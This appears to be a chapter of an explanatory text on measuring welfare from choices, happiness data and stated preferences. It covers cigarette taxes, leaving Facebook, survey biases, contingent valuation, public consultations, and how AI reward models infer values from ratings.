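So he smokes. If a tax makes buying the cigarette 2 units more painful, the total falls to −1 and he doesn't smoke, just as he had planned. He has avoided a cigarette that would have left him 4 units worse off overall. The same tax also stops a rational addict who gets 11 units of pleasure from a cigarette that does 10 units of harm, but it leaves him 1 unit worse off. A researcher who saw only their purchases couldn't tell the two men apart.

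Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used happiness surveys to decide between the theories. They matched cigarette taxes in American states and Canadian provinces to national surveys that asked people how happy they were. The American data cover 1973 to 1998, and the Canadian data cover seven years between 1985 and 1998. Because a tax changes who smokes, Gruber and Mullainathan used age, education, income and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to smoke, rather than simply comparing smokers with non-smokers. Then they tested whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to that of unlikely ones in the same place.

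In both countries, likely smokers became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the probability of answering "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points for someone certain to smoke, compared with someone certain not to. In Canada the figure was 0.048 points. The results held when Gruber and Mullainathan allowed for unemployment, for separate trends in each state and for other taxes that might have paid for popular spending.

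However, the effects are suspiciously large. An American tax of 50 cents would do as much for a likely smoker as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, and extrapolating the results implies that a 60% fall in smoking would remove all unhappiness among American smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge that the effects are very large but consider them plausible given how badly smoking affects many smokers' lives.

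Later research is divided. Andrew Leicester and Peter Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, followed people in Britain for almost twenty years and also found that tobacco taxes raised the relative well-being of likely smokers. But Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, used data from 40 European countries and regions and found that higher prices lowered likely smokers' relative well-being, while bans on smoking in public places made smokers who wanted to quit more satisfied with their lives. A third theory of addiction, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, could explain both of Odermatt and Stutzer's results. If a smoker with a craving will pay any price, a tax only takes his money, but a ban may keep him from seeing other people smoke, which sets off the craving.

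Smokers' own statements point to a self-control problem more clearly than the tax studies do. Gruber and Mullainathan cite surveys in which eight out of ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would quit within five years, but only 31% of those did. Among the heaviest smokers, those who expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later as those who didn't. An adviser who inferred from a smoker's purchases that cigarettes made him better off would be ignoring what the smoker himself says about them.

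### Leaving Facebook, alone and together

Taxes and happiness can move together for many reasons, but random assignment rules most of them out. Before the American elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was about $100. The researchers then took the 61% who had asked for less than $102 and chose at random which of them to pay. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, by 0.09 standard deviations. People also reported feeling better when asked by text message how they felt at that moment, but this improvement wasn't statistically significant.

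Allcott and colleagues found similar results in a much larger experiment before the 2020 election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). Among 19,857 Facebook users, staying off for six weeks instead of one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. Among 15,585 Instagram users, the improvement was 0.04.

These effects are small, but a month without Facebook is also a small change. As a rough illustration, if life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, then 0.09 standard deviations is 0.18 points. Over four weeks, that comes to about 0.014 WELLBYs, worth £180 at HM Treasury's price. So judged by preferences, the typical user would lose about $100 by leaving for a month, but judged by life satisfaction, a user would gain more than that.

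Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that a person's preferences can also conflict with each other. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they offered more than 1,000 American college students real money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

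A student can give both answers without being confused or weak-willed. She may get little from TikTok except not being the only one who hasn't seen the videos, so she can quit without being left out only if her friends quit too. Each answer is good evidence about a different comparison, and someone who knew only the first would conclude that TikTok makes her better off. The same could be true of drivers. A man who drives because the bus gets stuck in traffic would lose by giving up his car alone, but he might gain if a charge persuaded thousands of drivers to give up theirs. His daily choice to drive is evidence about the city as it is now, but the council has to compare that city with one where the charge has reduced traffic.

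### Why do the measures disagree?

Suppose Ben asks for $100 to leave Facebook for a month, takes the money and turns out to be happier. We could explain this in at least four ways, and each suggests a different test.

Perhaps he expected to be lonelier without Facebook than he was. If so, we would expect him to ask for less money to leave it next time. Allcott and colleagues did find that people who had left Facebook valued it less afterwards, and that several weeks later they used it over a fifth less than people who had stayed. But we would see the same results if leaving had only broken a habit.

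People who overuse their phones because they lack self-control should welcome help limiting their use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott and colleagues gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set limits on their phone use for the following day. They cut their use by about 16% without being rewarded for it. Using a model of habit and temptation, the researchers estimated that poor self-control causes 31% of social media use. The limits are direct evidence that people want to use their phones less, while the 31% depends on the model.

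If he is in a collective trap, the price he asks to leave Facebook should fall, or turn into an offer to pay, when his friends leave too. If he wants Facebook for something other than happiness, such as following the news or organising his football team, he should stand by his choice even after seeing his own results. Such a motive is plausible, because the people who left Facebook in 2018 also knew less about the news.

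More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, and most datasets contain none of the tests. Even a perfect test of the last explanation wouldn't settle what is good for Ben, because a hedonist would still say he is worse off if he is less happy.

### Averaging the evidence

An adviser with several imperfect measures might hope to avoid choosing between them by combining them. Suppose that, on some common scale of welfare, a survey of residents' preferences suggests that the road charge would have an effect of −2, with a standard error of 2, and life-satisfaction data from a similar city suggest +1, with a standard error of 1. The standard method weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

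$$\frac{-2 \times \frac{1}{4} + 1 \times 1}{\frac{1}{4} + 1} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

The life-satisfaction data get four times the weight of the survey, so the combined estimate is positive. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.9, which is smaller than either original standard error. If both figures estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, this is the best way to combine them. The difference of 3 between them is not worrying, since chance could easily produce it when the standard errors are this large.

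But suppose the residents were answering as the pensioner did, with night cleaners in mind. Then the survey measures what residents think of the policy, while the other data measure how satisfied people are with their lives. The combined figure of 0.4 isn't an estimate of anything. A bigger sample would make this worse. With sixteen times as many respondents, the survey's standard error would fall to 0.5 and the combined figure would become −1.4. The adviser would then oppose the charge without learning anything new about anyone's welfare.

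Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that every measure shares. Suppose both sets of data come from people with time to fill in questionnaires, who drive less than average, and that this makes both estimates too high by 1. The combined figure is also too high by 1, and the true answer is more likely to be around −0.6. The small standard error would therefore make the adviser overconfident.

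Errors can also overlap in part, for instance when the weather on the day of the interviews affects both answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight for the survey is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2 - \rho\,\sigma_S\,\sigma_L}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_S\,\sigma_L}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard errors of the survey and the life-satisfaction data. With a correlation of 0.5, this is (1 − 1)/(5 − 2), which is zero. The survey then adds nothing, and the best estimate is simply +1.

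The adviser could try to allow for bias by increasing each standard error to reflect its own doubts about the measure. Suppose it thinks the survey could easily be wrong by 3 as a measure of welfare, and the life-satisfaction data by 1. Adding the squares of these figures to the squares of the standard errors gives variances of 13 and 2, and a combined estimate of 0.6. If its doubts are the other way round, the variances are 5 and 10 and the estimate is −1. The sign depends on which measure the adviser trusts more as a guide to welfare, and Hersch argued that the evidential account can't settle that.

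The adviser would do better to show the council both estimates and find out why they differ. It could ask residents who oppose the charge what they think it costs, whether they expect their own lives to get worse, and whether they would still object if the night buses improved. If most of them are worried about the cleaners, the adviser should leave the −2 out of the average, and the council should answer their concern as an objection to the policy.

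## How reliable are stated preferences?

The adviser's follow-up questions would help most if residents already had settled views. But many people decide what they think of an unfamiliar proposal only when asked, and how they are asked affects what they decide. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. The answers an adviser collects therefore partly reflect the design of the questionnaire.

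### Two bets

The best-known demonstration comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the two bets pay almost the same:

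$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

The researchers asked 173 students whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they asked for the lowest price at which each student would sell a ticket for each bet. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. They rarely chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet.

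Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. The $4 prize for the safe bet is already close to a sensible price, but the $16 prize for the long shot is about $12 too high. On average, people priced long shots $3.56 above what the bets were worth and safe bets 7 cents below. When people choose between two bets, they have no such number to start from, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

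Anyone who puts a higher price on one bet but would rather play another can lose money. Suppose a woman prices a long shot at $6 and a safe bet at $3.50, but would rather play the safe bet. A dealer sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $3.50. She now has no bet and $2.50 less than she started with.

The students rated their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when they reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Carelessness doesn't either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's version with real money, 14 students considered every bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. One student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and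 550.

When Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the gamblers also reversed their preferences. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit the finding, with better incentives and a list of thirteen possible flaws, but confirmed it instead. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

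Preference reversals also happen without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in eighteen months and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Slovic explains this by compatibility: people give more weight to features measured in the same units as their answer. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. So residents are likely to give money more weight if the council asks how much they would pay for cleaner air than if it asks which of two versions of the city they would rather live in, and neither answer is more their real preference than the other.

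These were odd bets of nearly equal value, and nobody had thought about them before. A driver who has sat in the same traffic for ten years has more experience on which to base a preference. We should expect preferences to depend most on how the question is asked when the subject is new to people, as many policies are.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

Some people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. In one experiment, 24% gave an opinion. When the interviewers offered "haven't thought much about this issue" as an answer, only 4% did.

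HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the question online in 2013, with an "unsure" option, and 15% gave an opinion. They told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When they attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. An adviser would be wrong to read these answers as views about the act, although relying on a party you trust isn't foolish when you know nothing else about a law.

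Sturgis and Smith's *Fictitious issues revisited* found that 15% of people in Britain supported or opposed an invented Monetary Control Bill, and 11% an invented Agricultural Trade Bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, but those who knew more about politics were less likely to. The answers weren't random, as Labour voters tended to favour the trade bill, perhaps because they thought it was about helping poor countries. If so, they were reporting a sincere preference about a different policy, and residents who have only vaguely heard of the road charge may do the same.

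### Wording, order and the person asking

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and only 22% chose the first programme.

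Politicians who give bills attractive names presumably hope the names will win support. Sheppard (2022) found that a tactical title could change people's opinions of a law, although left-leaning participants showed no such effect. A council might likewise get more support for a "clean air zone" than for a "congestion charge", but it can't count on that. *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances* (Doherty, Garbarski and Guzman Rivera, 2023) found that presenting different considerations about a new and little-known policy towards immigrants made no detectable difference.

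The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In 1948 pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. According to Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 36% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters. The first figure is not necessarily the true one, because the earlier question reminded people of a good reason to say yes, that both countries should follow the same rule, and some might have thought of it themselves with more time.

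People also want to look good to whoever is asking. Christopher Leggett and colleagues tested this at Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina. Interviewers questioned some visitors, while others filled in the form themselves. *Social Desirability Bias in Contingent Valuation Surveys Administered Through In-Person Interviews* (2003) reports that visitors said they would pay 23% to 29% more when an interviewer asked.

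### Promising money and paying it

A resident may also answer strategically to get the policy she wants at the lowest cost to herself. If she expects to pay what she says the night bus is worth to her, she has a reason to name a low figure and let others pay. If the government is paying, she has a reason to exaggerate.

Peter Bohm tested this in Stockholm by asking people how much they would pay to watch a new television programme, which he would show only if the total covered the cost. In *Estimating Demand for Public Goods* (1972), he reports that people who expected to pay the amount they named offered 7.6 kronor on average, and people who expected to pay nothing named 8.8. The difference is in the direction that theory predicts, but it is small and could be due to chance. A trade association with millions at stake in a new regulation has much more reason to misstate its preferences than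 Bohm's participants did.

Bohm got a higher average, 10.2 kronor, from people who answered a hypothetical question. This gap between hypothetical and real payments, called hypothetical bias, can be much larger. In *Homegrown Values and Hypothetical Surveys* (1995), Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström asked people whether they would buy an electric juicer. When the question was hypothetical, 41% said yes, but only 11% bought it when they had to pay.

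James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). The median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, but the mean was 2.6 times, because a few studies had very large gaps. For consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (2020) that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. The gap varies so much that an adviser who divided survey answers about the road charge by 1.35 couldn't know whether that was too little or too much of a correction.

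People also say they would need much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt, in *A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (2014), put the typical ratio at a little over three. Part of that gap is reasonable, since people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The council therefore has to decide whether to ask drivers what they would pay to keep using the centre for free, or what they would accept to stop. The first question assumes that residents have a right to clean air, and the second assumes that drivers have a right to drive there for free. The survey can't determine which group has the right.

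### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If people value birds, saving more of them should be worth more. William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in oil-covered ponds. Some read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average amount offered per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

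Perhaps people pictured one oil-soaked bird and named a sum that felt generous. Defenders of such surveys point out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so respondents may reasonably have thought all three numbers trivial. Exxon also paid for the study, when it had a great deal to lose from such surveys.

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many were upset by the damage, and no market price reflects that kind of loss. Economists tried to measure it by asking people what they would pay to prevent such damage, a method called contingent valuation. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, estimated the loss to be at least $2.8 billion.

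The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel of experts whether courts should take such numbers seriously. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, led it. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good enough survey could be a starting point for a court, and it set demanding conditions:

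- Interviewers question a random sample, preferably face to face.
- Respondents vote yes or no on a programme at a stated cost, instead of naming a sum.
- The interviewer describes the programme accurately, and reminds people of other natural places and other uses for their money.
- People can decline to vote, and the interviewer asks why they voted as they did and checks that they understood.
- Researchers show that people will pay more to prevent greater damage.

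The vote also gives people less reason to answer strategically. If a majority decides and everyone pays the stated cost, a voter's best choice is to vote yes if the programme is worth at least that much to her and no otherwise. The Fort Sumter findings seem to weaken the case for preferring face-to-face interviews.

Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT and not the philosopher Daniel Hausman, wasn't persuaded. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he argued that twenty more years of research hadn't solved the problems of hypothetical bias, the gap between paying and accepting, and insensitivity to scale. He thinks people often make up their answers on the spot, and that governments should rely on experts and legislatures instead. He also wants surveys to pass a stricter test than the panel's. If $V(A)$ is what people would pay to clean up one lake, and $V(B \mid A)$ is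 what they would pay for a second once they have paid for the first, then

$$V(A \text{ and } B) = V(A) + V(B \mid A)$$

People might, for example, pay $50 for one lake and $45 more for a second when a survey offers them one at a time, but only $60 for both when it offers them together. They would pass the panel's test, because they would pay more for two lakes than for one. But a government could get a value of either $95 or $60 for the two lakes by choosing how to ask.

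Carson defended the method the same year in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available*. He argued that most careful surveys do respond to scale, and that a government which refuses to put any value on damage to nature will in practice often count it as zero. He and his colleagues had also compared stated values with values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on fishing trips. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the ratio of stated to inferred values averaged 0.89, so stated values weren't generally inflated. This is good evidence about places people use, but weaker evidence about a coast that most respondents will never see, where there is no behaviour to compare with and no real alternative to the method.

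After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a large team that included Carson carried out the most ambitious survey of this kind. Richard Bishop and colleagues describe it in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017). Respondents voted on a one-off tax to prevent similar damage in future. On average, households would pay $136 to prevent a shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent a longer one. The higher figure comes to $17.2 billion across all American households. BP had already reached a settlement with the government that put damage to natural resources at up to $8.8 billion.

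The survey met the panel's condition on scale, since $153 is more than $136. It is harder to say whether $17 is enough for the extra injuries. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train complained in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2012) that researchers usually test whether the difference is greater than zero and rarely whether it is big enough. Hausman is right that nobody knows how big it should be. But the survey makes it hard to believe that Americans placed no value on what the spill destroyed, and a calculation without the survey would have valued it at zero.

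### Who answers a consultation

A survey at least begins with a sample that researchers chose. In a public consultation respondents choose themselves, usually because they feel strongly or because answering is part of their job. If a share $p$ of residents opposes the road charge, and opponents and supporters respond at rates $r_o$ and $r_s$, then the share of responses that oppose it is

$$\frac{p\,r_o}{p\,r_o + (1-p)\,r_s}$$

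If 40% of people oppose the charge, and 2% of opponents respond but only 0.5% of supporters do, 73% of the responses will oppose it. Ten times as many responses at the same relative rates would still give 73%. The council could correct the figure only if it knew the response rates, which would require a proper survey.

The kinds of people who choose to respond to consultations on AI policy can differ widely from one consultation to another. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations in *Lost in Translation*. A United States agency received 326 comments on AI models that anyone can download, about one for every million Americans. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for adopting AI. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments but only 36% of the Australian submissions that the government published. In Colombia, academics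 sent 57.5% of the responses, and only one response came from someone classed as a private individual.

We can't safely conclude anything from this about what Colombians or Americans think. Colombia's ministry kept its consultation open for nine days, didn't attach the draft plan to its announcement, and first posted about it on social media five days before the deadline. The American agency asked 9 questions with 52 sub-questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found little outreach beyond official channels and speeches at Washington think tanks. Australia did more, keeping its consultation open for two months and holding a virtual town hall and a series of roundtables.

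Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really responded to what people said. The evidence is strong for Colombia, which published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The conclusion seems harsh on Australia, which published a report linking comments to specific measures and set up a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the governments both for hearing from an unrepresentative few and for not acting on what those few said. If the first criticism is right, officials have good reason not to count the comments like votes, but they can still learn from them. If a cleaner writes that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, the council has learned something important, even if she is not representative.

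Organised campaigns add thousands of near-identical letters to consultations, as they did for the water review in England and Wales. The signatories are usually real people who mean what they sign, and officials can easily see that the letters have one source. Language models make a shared source harder to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance, and Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. Because campaigns can now easily give each comment its own wording and arguments, officials who use software to count themes may mistake one campaign for the views of many separate people. But language models also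 help residents who struggle to write a formal letter, so rejecting all machine-assisted comments would exclude some of the people whom consultations already miss.

### What better questions can fix

Several of these errors shrink when researchers ask better questions. Giving people an easy way to say "I don't know" removed most opinions about the imaginary law. It also helps to ask about decisions with real consequences. In *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?* (2006), Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about a public water supply before they voted on it, and found no significant difference between their survey answers and the binding vote. The residents were considering an actual proposal that they would have to pay for.

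Making people trade one thing for another also helps, because almost everyone favours clean air and cheap travel if they can have both. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects the choice. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto, 2015) compared this method with real votes by Swiss citizens on which immigrants to naturalise. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the effects of features such as country of origin were on average within about 2 percentage points of their effects in the real votes.

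Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the same method to study how people want governments to regulate AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That average includes the many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

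The result on safety is robust. It hardly depended on which questions came first, and it was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check. It was also similar for the 23% who answered three factual questions about AI correctly and for everyone else. Respondents chose the proposal that appeared first 55.8% of the time, but the order was random, so this does not distort the comparison.

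The preference for government over company rules is much less reliable. It was only about 3 points overall, and 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first. That suggests respondents had almost no preference between the two when they began and developed one while answering. We can't tell from the data whether this was a considered view that took a few minutes to form or an effect of answering similar questions repeatedly.

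Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy does not match what citizens want, and that the American approach fits public preferences worst. Their evidence supports the direction of this mismatch. But respondents chose between "people's safety against AI harms" and "technological innovation in AI" without being told how much of either they would gain or lose, and their answers had no consequences. Someone who chose safety in that survey might still oppose a rule that delayed a new cancer drug by two years. An adviser could fairly tell a government that most people lean towards safety, but not how strict a law they would accept.

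A better survey could include costs and ask the same people again a year later, but respondents still couldn't weigh consequences that nobody can yet foresee. People who never answer surveys may also differ from those who do in ways that weighting by age or education can't correct. Repeated choices in markets that penalize inconsistency teach people to give consistent answers, but not which of their original answers was right. Someone who prefers a safe bet but puts a higher price on a long shot can become consistent by changing either answer. Repetition is also impractical for policies such as a road charge, which a city can't introduce dozens of times while residents learn.

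Even with a flawless questionnaire, people's stated preferences can depend on which question it asks. Some residents will vote for a £5 clean-air charge but say that cleaner air is worth £2 to them. If a council is deciding whether to introduce the £5 charge, the vote is the better guide because it concerns that specific decision.

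## What can an AI system learn about welfare from choices and ratings?

People rarely vote on the exact question a policy raises, so AI systems mostly learn what people value from choices made for other reasons, such as buying cigarettes or clicking on the better of two chatbot answers. To infer values from these choices, a system needs a model of how people choose.

The usual model allows for mistakes. If $U(c)$ is how much a person values option $c$, the probability of choosing it rises with the exponential of that value:

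$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here β describes how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β for self-control in the theory of addiction. When β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers use the same formula to interpret actions, comparisons and sentences, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

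When there are two options, the observed choices reveal only a product:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,\bigl(U(A)-U(B)\bigr)$$

Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette on 80% of his breaks, and treat $U$ as his welfare. Then β times the difference in $U$ between smoking and not smoking is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, each cigarette benefits him by 1.39. If β is 2, he chooses more carefully, and the benefit is only 0.69. If β is −1, he tends to pick the worse option, and each cigarette harms him by 1.39. All three explanations predict the same 80% rate, so observing more of his breaks would not show which is true.

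A researcher can avoid the problem by setting β to 1. If the true β is positive, this changes only the scale and not the ranking of one person's options. But it can distort comparisons between people, since two smokers with identical habits could differ in how much they care and how carefully they choose. It also assumes that the man doesn't smoke against his own interest, which may be what we wanted to find out.

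### Telling wants from mistakes

The smoker is a simple case of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function (what he wants) and a "planner" (everything that turns his wants into actions, including his biases). For any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour we observe, so behaviour alone can't rule out any theory of what the smoker wants.

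This problem is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. We can narrow down someone's goals by watching him in many different situations if we know that he always chooses well. But if we don't know how he goes wrong, watching him in more situations may not help, because he could go wrong differently in each.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Consider four explanations of everything the smoker does:

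- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he does.
- At every moment he wants to do anything else, and always picks what he wants least.
- He wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- He enjoys smoking and wants a long life, but he gives in to cravings and underestimates some risks.

Only the last explanation is sensible, but the other three are about as short as an explanation can be. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and these three add only a line or two to that. The sensible explanation needs much more detail about how strong each bias is and when it operates. Even if a system found it, reversing both the reward function and the planner would give another explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. In that explanation, the man wants the opposite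 of what we thought and acts against his own wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. Even without that claim, a system that relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to choose the sensible explanation over the reversed one, and so almost no reason to prefer helping the smoker to doing the opposite.

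Most smokers say they want to quit. Saying so is behaviour, just as buying cigarettes is, and it is evidence of what a smoker wants only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. Trusting his purchases over his words requires a different assumption, which his behaviour doesn't support any better.

### Which assumptions would help?

People regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

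One such assumption is that a person is equally reliable in different decisions. Suppose the smoker picks the cheaper of two identical tins of soup 80% of the time when the difference is £1. If saving money is good for him, and he is as reliable with cigarettes as with soup, then smoking on a break is worth £1 to him. This gives a definite answer, but a craving could make him less reliable with cigarettes.

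A system could instead estimate specific biases, such as impatience, along with what people want. Psychology experiments suggest which biases to include, but the system may treat any bias missing from the list as a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more general approach, which treats errors as the result of limited time and mental effort. That might explain why a commuter never looks up the bus timetable, but it less obviously explains why an addict lights another cigarette.

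Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only with four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in, which fits two explanations. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and expect him to because of his confidence. If we could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. For a human Alice, this would require knowing what the relevant activity in her brain represents, and that takes assumptions too.

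People's shared judgement is an obvious but limited source for all these assumptions, because people agree less than they seem to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Somebody therefore has to choose which assumptions to make. One adviser might assume that drivers are stuck in a habit they would be glad to lose, and another that they have weighed up the alternatives. Both assumptions could fit the same traffic data and lead to opposite advice about the road charge, so an adviser should tell the council which one it has made.

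### How a reward model learns from ratings

Developers of chatbots use the same choice model to learn from ratings. A rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. The developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score $s$, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}}$$

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. This is the smoker's formula with β set to 1. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

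If raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, its score will be 1.39 higher than the other's, as with the smoker. This could happen because every rater slightly prefers that answer but picks the other by mistake one time in five, or because the answer is better for four-fifths of the raters and worse for the rest. A reward model usually can't distinguish these cases, because its training data don't include who the raters were or what they needed.

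Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, with hidden context, ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election using this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them. The reward model's top option is therefore the one with the highest average share of wins against the others.

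Suppose 100 residents rate three proposals, and each resident always picks the one that would be best for his or her own welfare:

| | Night bus | Cycle lane | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each of 60 residents who would use the bus | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Welfare of each of 40 residents whom it would wake | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 260 | 100 | 0 |
| Average share of wins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

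The night bus produces the most welfare, and 60% of residents prefer it to each alternative. But the reward model ranks the cycle lane first, because everyone prefers the lane to no change. The best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for the lane, 0 for the bus and −1.2 for no change. These scores imply that 58% of residents prefer the lane to the bus, although 60% prefer the bus.

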